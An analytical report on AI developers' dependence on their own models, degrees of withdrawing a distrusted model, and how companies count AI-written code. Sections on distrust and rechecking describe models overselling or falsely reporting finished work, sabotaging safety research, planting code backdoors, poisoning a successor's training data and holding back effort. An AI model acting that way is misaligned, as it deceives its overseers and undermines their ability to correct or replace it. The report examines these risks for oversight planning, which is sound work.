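# AI Developers' Dependence on Their Own Models, and Whether They Could Stop Using One

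## What it means for an AI developer to depend on its own model

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They also use those models for their own work, including building the next model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase as of May 2026. Could a developer stop using the model that writes most of its code if it found reason to distrust that model?

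Whether a developer could stop using its own model matters because finding a fault in the model does not fix it. The developer still has to take the model off the work where the fault could do harm, and keep the company running in the meantime. It may also have limited time, since the current model helps to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude" as evidence of a wider push to automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. The near-term worry is that such a model could manipulate how its developer trains the successor, and also the evidence the developer uses to judge the successor's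 safety. Discovering a fault after that point is worth much less, because the company would be replacing the faulty model with one it had helped to build.

A company will also want more proof before it acts against a model that is hard to replace. Evidence against a model will probably arrive in pieces, most of them open to an innocent explanation. A vague suspicion is enough to justify a switch that takes an afternoon, but managers will want something close to proof before they give up months of progress against competitors, and they will keep using the model while they look for it.

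A company that promises to pause development may still be unable to stop using its own model. Anthropic (2026) stated in April, on its page of policy updates, that it remains free to pause the development of its AI systems whenever it sees fit. But a company can pause work on its next model and keep using the current one for everything else, and it would have to if its staff had no other way to do their work.

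### How the work is organized

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two main technical jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, build simulated environments for training models, and collect or generate data.

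Most engineering work at an AI company consists of changes to its code. One person writes a change, another checks it for mistakes (code review), and it then merges into the codebase that everyone's work runs on. Some of that code controls training runs, in which large numbers of chips adjust a model's internal values using large amounts of data. Researchers also run smaller experiments to find out what is worth trying at full scale. The company tests finished models for ability and safety, then monitors what they do once they are in use.

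Developers now use models at nearly all of these points. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input, can work out for itself how to solve a loosely described problem. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. When a routine upgrade there began crashing training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. Toner and colleagues describe another use that outsiders seldom hear about, in which researchers have language models act as judges on a massive scale, filtering training data and grading answers that people would once have graded. Anthropic also plans to have AI search the logs of all its critical development work for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, including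 the AI systems themselves.

The work left to people is mostly choosing problems, judging results and, increasingly, checking. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that much the same is true of human attention in general. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produce would take so much of the week that employees build tools to monitor the agents instead.

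Internal use is a developer's use of its own models for its own work, and it can involve models the public has never seen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how to govern internal use, opens by predicting that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that build them. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported heavy internal use of a model that Anthropic did not plan to release.

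### Use and dependence

A company's dependence on a model is how much work it would lose or delay, and for how long, if it lost that model. A company can use a model heavily without depending on it much. For example, a delivery driver might follow a navigation app on every trip but lose only a minute switching to another if it stops working. If no other app covers the area, and the driver no longer knows the streets after years of following the app, losing it for a day would make that day's parcels late. The driver depends on the app more in the second case, despite using it the same amount.

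How much an AI developer depends on its own model depends partly on the fallback, which is whatever would do the work if the model were gone. The fallback could be an older model, a rival's model or people. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how well any of these would do the work, so even a perfectly accurate share can't establish how dependent a company is. The share can also understate dependence. A model that only reads logs for signs of trouble adds nothing to the share, yet it could be very hard to replace if there are now more logs than people can read.

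The effect of losing the model could also change over time. Engineers might fill a week with planning and reviewing existing work, then run out of such tasks. Or the first week might be the worst, because everyone is rearranging their habits, and things improve from there. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Some observers find this dependence unremarkable. Toner and colleagues report the view that AI in research is comparable to modern programming languages or digital spreadsheets, which people also adopted and never gave up. The comparison seems fair about how much people depend on these tools, since accountants also rely heavily on spreadsheets. It is less convincing about the reasons for stopping, because developers might stop using a model if they suspect it has aims of its own, a concern that hardly arises with spreadsheets.

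### Why a developer might distrust its model

Signs of misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, are the most discussed reason for distrust. Mild signs are common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that in everyday work, models oversell what they have done, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A company can tolerate this by checking more, although frequent sloppy reports might make a deliberately false one harder to recognize. Some behavior has been bad enough for a developer to act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model in 2026 after failures that its tests had missed.

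The more serious possibility is that the model could sabotage the organization that depends on it. In an April 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered how a model with powerful access inside an organization could tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic did not believe that this model had dangerous goals of that kind.

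A security breach would raise a different doubt. Even if the model was sound when the company tested it, the company might not know whether the copy it is now using is the same one. Anthropic's policy asks developers to account for unauthorized modification of models and for malicious insiders, up to the chief executive.

Tampering can also happen earlier, during training. Several attendees at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe raised the possibility that malicious actors could deliberately cultivate unwanted goals in a model. An attacker could attempt this through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until some trigger appears. Anthropic expects narrowly targeted backdoors to be especially difficult to catch, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical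 Weapon Development, Deception*. A developer that suspects such a backdoor may never be able to confirm it.

Developers do not think they are in this position now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. A developer can believe all of this and still want to be able to stop using its model in case these judgments are wrong.

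### Four degrees of withdrawal

Withdrawal means that a developer stops using a model inside the company, either entirely or for some tasks. It can range from a small restriction to giving up AI altogether.

1. Cutting the model's permissions. The model keeps working but can no longer, say, change training code or grade safety tests, and a person or another model takes over those tasks. This protects the company only as well as the company understands where the danger lies.

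2. Returning to the previous model. The developer gives up one generation of ability and keeps most of its tools and habits. This helps if the fault is new. If both models learned from the same poisoned data, the older one may have the same backdoor.

3. Dropping a whole model family. A family is a line of models from one developer, such as Claude or GPT, with much of their data, code and training methods in common. If the suspicion falls on something they share, every member is suspect, and the fallback has to be a model from outside.

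4. Working without AI. A developer would come to this if it had no outside model that it could both obtain and trust. People are then the only fallback.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy contained rules that resemble the milder degrees. They applied to models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. Anthropic could block some of the model's responses, or switch to a less capable model in a particular domain. If such measures were not enough, it would take the model out of deployment and replace it with a less dangerous one. The policy also committed the company to run exercises for emergencies. It named a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights (the stored numbers that make up a model), and severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in deployed models. It did not name the loss of the model that Anthropic's own engineers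 worked with. Anthropic replaced this version with a complete rewrite in February 2026.

Working without AI may be a less safe fallback than it seems, even though every one of these companies once worked that way. Anthropic describes its early years, from 2021 to 2023, as people writing code and documents on laptops. Those people maintained code that they and their colleagues had written. Anyone who took over now would face a codebase whose recent parts came largely from a model, and might also be out of practice. In Anthropic's research on its own staff, some employees worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code.

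A developer might therefore lose little by going back to its previous model but a great deal by giving up AI altogether. When a company says "We could stop using it," the claim is hard to assess until the company specifies which of the two it means.

### Stopping and rechecking

Withdrawing a model ends only its future use. The code it wrote is still in the codebase, later models have already learned from data it generated, and researchers have based plans on experiments it ran. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic set out pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, and the harm from several of them would continue after the model was withdrawn. For instance, the model could hold back its best work on safety research, write backdoors into code to help a future misaligned model, or poison that model's training data.

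Rechecking past work is therefore a separate job from switching models. A company could switch in an hour and then spend a year reviewing what the old model did. That review depends on good records, and it can uncover real problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents that were all found by reviewing transcripts of earlier tests.

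It also needs a reviewer. People could read only part of such a volume, so the obvious choice is another AI model, quite possibly from the same family. Anthropic tried something like this on a small scale for its August 2026 risk report. It gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model first wrote that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It called the section largely faithful and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The criticisms suggest that the exercise was worth doing, but it could not rule out a fault common to the Claude family, because the reviewer might have the same fault. Where AI systems do much of the research behind a risk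 assessment, Anthropic's policy calls for careful analysis of the possibility that much of the key evidence is suspect.

### What the available evidence can answer

Company statements about AI-written code can show how much of its work a company does with its model, if the company explains what it counted. Internal records and staff surveys are better evidence of dependence, because they can show which tasks the model does and what employees believe they would lose without it. Companies occasionally let outsiders see internal information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive non-public data but kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published.

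Controlled experiments that compare similar work with and without AI can measure uplift, which is how much faster or more productive the work becomes. They don't show how a company would cope with losing a model after reorganizing around it. The best evidence for that is a case in which a developer actually lost or withdrew a model, since it can show what replaced it and how long that took. Where no developer has tried a given degree of withdrawal, people can only infer what would probably happen from what they know about costs, skills and substitutes.

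## Company statements about how much code AI writes

Most public claims about internal use are a single number, the AI-written share, which is the percentage of new code that a company credits to AI. Executives tend to give this number in speeches or interviews and rarely define it.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has repeatedly stated the share of the company's new code that AI generates. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, reported Pichai telling investors in October 2024 that it was more than a quarter. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still reported 75% in October 2026.

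Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. In October 2025 Dario Amodei said AI wrote about 90% of the code for most teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding agent Claude Code, said it wrote 100% of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of everyone else's. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Cherny and also gives a company spokesperson's figure of 70% to 90% for the whole company. In May 2026 the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on an investing podcast, according to TechSpot, while *When AI builds itself* gave more than 80% for the same month. The newest figure is the 90% in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's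 filing to go public.

The speakers were almost certainly counting different things. Taken in order, their figures show the share of code written by AI rising to 100%, falling by a fifth and then recovering, which almost certainly didn't happen.

Other companies have said less. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. For OpenAI, Nolan cites only a researcher with the pseudonym Roon, who claims that AI writes 100% of their own code.

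| Date | Speaker | Figure | Unit counted | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai | Over 25% | "New code" | Google | McKenna |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella | 20–30% | Not given | Some Microsoft projects | TechSpot |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | "New code" | Google | Semafor |
| October 2025 | Dario Amodei | About 90% | Not given | Most teams at Anthropic | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
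| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | 100% | Proposed code changes | Cherny's own work | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Not given | Anthropic | Nolan |
| January 2026 | "Roon" | 100% | Not given | One OpenAI researcher | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai | 75% | "New code" | Google | Semafor |
| April 2026 | Meta (a target) | Similar to Google's, by mid-2026 | Not given | Meta | Semafor |
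| May 2026 | Krishna Rao | "90%-plus" | Not given | Anthropic | TechSpot |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | LeMagIT headline | 90% | Not given | "Claude's code" | LeMagIT |

Meta's target is easy to misread when its unit is left out. According to TechSpot, internal documents call for 65% of engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. That is mainly a count of people. If every engineer wrote the same amount and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet the target with AI involved in only about half of its code, not the three quarters a reader of the table would reasonably expect.

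### How Google's researchers count

To compute a share, a company divides the code it credits to AI by all the code it counts. Both halves of that fraction involve choices. Google's researchers have published theirs, first in Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*. Their measure concerns code completion, in which the editor suggests how the current line or block might continue and the engineer accepts or ignores the suggestion:

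AI-written share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

If an engineer types 300 characters and accepts another 300 from the model, the model's share of the code is 50%. The share at Google was also 50% in June 2024. Two years earlier, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* had reported that the fraction of code added by machine learning was 2.6%.

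The 2024 formula leaves out text that engineers copy and paste. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) includes this text in the total, except for very long pastes and whole files. For the same engineers and code over the same four weeks of March 2025, AI's share was 70.6% without pastes and 28.7% with them.

The gap is so wide because programmers paste a great deal. Together, the two results imply that of every 100 characters, AI supplied about 29, engineers typed about 12, and the remaining 59 or so were pasted. It isn't obvious how to count the pastes. An engineer who moves an old function into a new file hasn't written anything, so counting the move as human work understates AI's share. Leaving pastes out can also be wrong, because some of that text may come from a chatbot in another window, and neither version of the formula counts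 it as AI-written.

The share can also change for reasons that have little to do with what AI contributes. When Google's team began to store and reuse recent suggestions, so that they appeared faster and more consistently, the share rose by 41% relative to its earlier level. The formula also still counts accepted text that an engineer later deletes. The average accepted suggestion at Google was 62 characters long. If an engineer accepts one, deletes it and types 62 characters instead, the formula gives a share of 50%, even though the code contains no AI text. Tabachnyk and colleagues treat the measure as a "proxy" for productivity, which they say is harder to measure.

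### Does Google's 75% use this measure?

Pichai's statements don't specify whether he is counting characters, lines or code changes. In 2024 he spoke of code "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers", as Futurism quoted him from the call. In 2026 the phrase was "AI-generated & approved by engineers", according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026).

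Google's researchers reported 50% in June 2024, and Pichai told investors "more than a quarter" four months later. Unless the share had halved in between, Pichai was not using the formula that leaves out pastes. The formula that includes them fits much better, since it gave 28.7% in March 2025, between Pichai's October 2024 figure and the roughly 30% that Kanchwala gives for 2025. A difference in formulas would explain why Google published two such different numbers in the same year, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

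The guess is less useful for the 75% figure, because by April 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who supervise agents, and an agent can write a whole change without anyone accepting suggestions in an editor. Google must have either extended its old formula to cover such work or adopted a new one. Some of the rise from 25% to 75% could therefore come from a change in what Google counts, though probably not most of it.

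A company's figure for AI-written code can include code written with a competitor's model. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, but that some employees at Google DeepMind, its AI research arm, may also use Anthropic's Claude Code. A share for "AI" would count both, so it would overstate Google's reliance on Gemini by an unknown but probably small amount.

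### What Anthropic's 80% covers

Anthropic's "more than 80%" is the most clearly defined of the company-wide claims. *When AI builds itself* explains in a footnote that Anthropic counts the lines merged to production, meaning into the code its products and systems run on, and calculates the share it can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025.

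Anthropic calls this a conservative measurement because its system for attributing lines misses some of what Claude wrote, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary software generates automatically as well as code that people wrote.

In an invented example, engineers merge 100,000 lines of code in a month. The system credits 82,000 to Claude and misses another 2,000 that Claude wrote. Ordinary software generates 6,000, and people write the other 10,000 by hand. The company would report 82%. But Claude wrote 89% of the lines that weren't generated automatically (84,000 of 94,000).

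The footnote also explains that Anthropic's leaders have used a higher number, 90% or more, because their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. For example, a researcher might have Claude write a script to plot the results of one experiment and never open the script again. People probably hand over this kind of work more readily than changes to production code because mistakes in it do less harm, so including it should raise the share of code written by AI.

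Which count is more useful depends on the concern. Someone who suspects that a model has planted backdoors will care most about merged lines, because that code keeps running after the model is gone. But much research happens in experimental code, and losing the model would also affect that work.

The measure is less conservative in other ways. It counts lines, so a model that takes 40 lines to do what an engineer would do in 25 gets credit for all 40. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it credits a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote. And a high share doesn't show that people have stopped writing code. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so the one fifth or less that isn't credited to Claude could still be more lines per engineer than their entire daily output in 2024.

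### One week of work, three shares

In a hypothetical week, an engineer asks a coding agent for a large new feature. The agent writes 600 lines, which go into the codebase as one commit (a saved set of changes). The engineer also makes nine small fixes in the editor, each in its own commit. The fixes total 200 lines, and half of that text comes from accepted code-completion suggestions. Finally, the agent writes a 400-line script to test an idea that doesn't work out, and the engineer throws the script away. Every line is 40 characters long.

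| What the company counts | AI | Total | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All characters written, merged or not | 44,000 | 48,000 | 92% |
| Merged lines, with the nine fixes credited to the engineer | 600 | 800 | 75% |
| Commits that the agent wrote | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Counting characters gives the highest share because it includes the discarded script and the suggestions the engineer accepted. Counting commits gives the lowest because a commit counts once whether it has 600 lines or two. The company could even report 100% by counting every commit in which AI had some part, since the engineer used code completion in all nine fixes. It could honestly report any of these four numbers, but an executive choosing one for a speech would probably not pick the 10%.

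TechSpot lists figures from about a dozen companies and cautions that some refer to new code, others to shipped code or to AI-assisted work. The financial company Chime reported that its share of AI-assisted code went from 29% to 84% in four months. Its engineers may have changed their habits that quickly, but code can count as "assisted" even when AI contributed little to it, so a company can reach a high share by giving everyone a tool that helps a little with everything.

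### Why the claims might run high

Executives have mostly given these figures to people they want as investors or customers. Pichai gave the "more than a quarter" figure on an earnings call when, as McKenna notes, critics were accusing technology companies of talking up AI without showing any savings. He announced the 75% figure at Google's conference for cloud customers. Amodei gave the 90% figure on stage with Salesforce's chief executive at Salesforce's conference. Cherny runs the product that his claim advertises.

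Anthropic's motive for publishing the 80% figure has become more direct since October 26, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to offer shares to the public. Investors were already using the figure. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note on the expected offering, cites it as internal validation of the company's product. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of the business plan is AI that builds better AI. If he is right, a high share of AI-written code is evidence that the plan is working, which gives the company a strong reason to publish it.

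Anthropic also has a non-commercial motive for publicizing its 80% figure. It published the figure in a paper arguing that the world should have the option to slow AI development, and that argument is more urgent if AI is already doing much of the work. Companies also have some reason not to boast about automated coding, since doing so invites bad publicity when they lay people off. TechSpot's impression is that much of the industry thinks the boast is worth the risk.

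Staff may have their own reasons to raise the share of code that AI writes. When managers set a target for AI use, as Meta's have, an engineer has an incentive to ask an agent to fix a typo that the engineer could fix in five seconds.

Some press coverage drops or obscures the qualifications that readers need to compare one company with another. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Amodei on "most teams", but its headline gives 90% for the company's code. Nolan's article rounds Nadella's range for some projects to about 30% of the code at Microsoft. It also opens by reporting that Anthropic's engineers no longer write the code behind its products, and gives the spokesperson's figure of 70% to 90% only much later. The same spokesperson gave a figure of about 90% for Claude Code, which is one product. LeMagIT's headline about "Claude's code" could refer to something similarly narrow,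 or to all the code Anthropic writes.

Outsiders cannot settle such questions by recounting the code themselves, because the codebases are private. An audit would be possible in principle, since Anthropic has already shown METR non-public data for other purposes. Until someone does one, the public has to rely on the company for both the count and the rule for what gets counted.

Some Google employees have been less impressed with its AI than the chief executive. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports that staff were sharing jokes about how bad the AI was at writing code and how it made their jobs harder. The 75% figure could still be accurate, because code counts as AI-written even if an engineer spent an hour correcting it before approving it. But the complaints make the figure harder to treat as a measure of how much engineers would miss the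 tool. Some might be glad to lose it, although the employees who joke about it probably don't represent everyone who uses it.

### What survives the doubts

Despite these problems, the growth appears to be real, since comparisons that hold the measure fixed also show it. Google's researchers applied the formula without pastes in June 2024 and again in March 2025, and the share rose from 50% to 70.6%. That rise came before most of the growth that Pichai later announced, and it was reported in technical papers about editor design, where there was less to gain from exaggeration. Anthropic's rise from low single digits to more than 80% is probably too large to be explained by the problems with counting lines. If a third of the lines credited to Claude were padding and were removed, Claude would still have written more than 70% of the rest.

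The spokesperson's range also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company could have let Cherny's more flattering "pretty much 100%" stand but gave a reporter a lower figure. A few months later, it published a figure lower than the one its own leaders had been using and explained the difference.

The evidence that AI's share of code has grown is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. It seems safe to conclude that AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic, and it very likely does at Google too. Whether Anthropic's true share in May 2026 was 80% or 90% depends mostly on what one counts, and the gap between Anthropic and Google might shrink or widen considerably if both counted the same way.

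### What outsiders can check

Public code provides evidence independent of the companies' statements, though it covers different programmers. Many programmers keep their work on GitHub, where anyone can read the public projects. Some coding agents add a line to each commit naming the agent as a co-author, and outsiders can search for those lines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, to Claude Code.

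The Next Web gives no source for this figure, which doesn't appear in the Anthropic paper that the article describes. The two numbers imply about 58 million public commits a week, roughly a fifth of the 275 million that Anthropic reports for all of GitHub. That is plausible if most activity on GitHub is private. But labels like these are a weak guide to how much code AI writes, because users can turn them off and code pasted from a chatbot never had one. A label also covers a whole commit, even if the agent wrote little of it.

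Researchers can avoid relying on labels by training a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell AI-written code from human-written code. Daniotti and colleagues did this in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They applied their classifier to functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) written in Python and posted on GitHub. Nolan reports that about 29% of the functions from the United States were AI-written, with lower shares in other countries.

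This count is valuable because the researchers weren't selling the product, but a classifier makes mistakes in both directions. If it misses a fifth of AI-written functions and wrongly flags one in twenty human ones, a true share of 30% comes out as 27.5%. Researchers can correct for that if they know the error rates, but the rates may shift whenever a new model writes in a new style. Research also takes time to publish, and a year's delay can leave a figure badly out of date. And a result for public Python functions can't confirm or refute a claim about a private codebase at an AI company, where engineers have the newest models, including some unreleased ones, and don't pay to use them.

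Surveys also cover private code, but they rely on people's estimates. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals about their work in 2025, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code, according to EconoTimes. A survey of 1,129 senior developers by BairesDev, an outsourcing company, gave an average of 23.5% for AI-assisted code in the third quarter of the same year, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Differences in who answered and how the question was worded could easily account for the gap, so neither average is strong evidence. Still, both surveys and the classifier gave much lower shares for ordinary programmers than Anthropic claimed for itself.

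### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, or by September. At the Salesforce conference in October, he acknowledged that some people thought the prediction had been wrong, but said it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with.

The prediction failed as a forecast about code in general. Google put its own share of AI-written code at 50% that autumn, and outside estimates for ordinary programmers were lower still. The defence works only if "the code" means code at Anthropic and some of its customers, and people who heard the original prediction had no reason to interpret it that way.

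The forecast was probably too early even for Anthropic alone. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, the spokesperson gave a range with 90% as the upper end. The company can be well below 90% even if "most teams" have reached it. For example, if teams at 90% produce three quarters of the code and the rest are at 50%, the company is at 80%. By the stricter measure of merged lines, Anthropic reported only "more than 80%" fourteen months after Amodei spoke. It may have reached 90% some time before that if scripts and experiments are included, but no dated, clearly defined figure shows when.

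Amodei's forecast was early by perhaps a year for Anthropic, but it was much closer than a prediction that Claude's share of the company's code would stay under 20%. When he made it, Claude Code was about a month old, and Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had only recently been in the low single digits. He was more wrong about how quickly other companies would follow. Cherny seems to have repeated that error in January 2026, when he predicted that most of the industry would see similar numbers "in the coming months". By May, the figures that TechSpot collected from other companies mostly lay between 30% and 75%. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had allowed more time, predicting in 2025 that AI would generate 95% of code within five years.

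Amodei later made a more ambitious prediction. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he suggested that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. The share of code written by AI will be of little use in judging this prediction, because it could reach 100% while people still decided what to build and checked whether it worked.

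## Company records and staff surveys of internal AI use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their own systems and staff, including how much code engineers merge, how long agents run, which work staff hand over to AI, and how much less staff think they would produce without it. The companies chose which figures to publish, and AI models did much of the counting.

### Eight times as much code

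In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses two baselines for its claim that engineers now produce eight times as much code. The introduction compares the present with the period from 2021 to 2025. The fuller discussion compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, and there Anthropic reports that code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Because of that climb, the two comparisons can't both be exact. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, for example, eight times the 2024 level would be only 6.7 times the average for 2021 to 2025. The 2024 baseline is probably the right one, since the more detailed account uses it.

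Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It probably overstates dependence too, because some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic was never going to assign someone to those errors for that long, and the fixes would remain if Claude disappeared. The company would lose the chance to do more such work, which is a smaller problem than being unable to do work it needs every day. However, each engineer now has several times as much new code to maintain, most of it written by Claude.

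### What staff think they would lose

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

This answer suggests that the median researcher would produce about a quarter as much as they do now if all AI models disappeared, assuming people would work as well without AI as they did before they had it. They might do worse at first. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. The poll is also of little use for estimating the effect of returning to the previous model, a much more likely kind of withdrawal, because it compares Mythos Preview with no AI at all.

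Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's trials have shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

"Output" can also mean either the speed or the value of people's work, and a survey that METR (2026) published in May asked about each separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value when AI mostly helps with less important tasks. For example, a researcher who can run four times as many experiments will presumably run the most promising ones first, so the additional ones will tend to be less valuable.

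METR's respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026, while Anthropic's researchers estimated that it quadrupled their output that month. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model. METR also sees tentative reasons to doubt that its respondents' gains were as large as they reported.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic also used a staff survey as safety evidence in its February 2026 risk report. It had to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed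 it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticized almost every part of this survey's design. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing there was a 40% chance the model could replace a junior colleague. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could nudge people toward answers that made the model look less capable.

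Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher probability at first. Anthropic then sent those five direct messages to clarify their answers, which METR thought could bias the result because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It told METR that the person who never replied "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of that answer, and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review. METR had no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk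 was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating research.

This survey was about whether a model could replace a person. A developer planning to withdraw a model can't tell from the answer whether people could do its work instead. A model might be unable to do a junior researcher's whole job, yet read more logs in an hour than all the company's junior researchers could read in a month.

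METR's criticisms would still apply to a survey about withdrawing a model. A company that wanted to show it could manage without its model would have the same reason to prefer comforting answers. METR recommended three changes that would take little effort: a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option for very low probabilities, such as under 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

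### The pace of research as a whole

Anthropic doesn't think its research goes four times as fast if its researchers produce four times as much. In its August 2026 risk report, it stated that AI was making its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

A version of the report that Anthropic shared privately with METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less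 than two". In its review of the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A fourfold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because AI speeds up only some of the steps in research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organization, gives the relationship:

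overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the steps that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those steps become. Suppose writing code and analyzing results once took two thirds of a project's time, and waiting for experiments to run took the rest. If AI makes the first part four times as fast, the whole project goes twice as fast. Even if that part took no time, the project would go only three times as fast.

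The same arithmetic limits the damage from losing the model. In this example, each researcher's own part of the work would take four times as long, but the whole project would take only twice as long. A poll of individuals can therefore overstate the harm to the company, provided that people can still do the steps they had handed over to the model.

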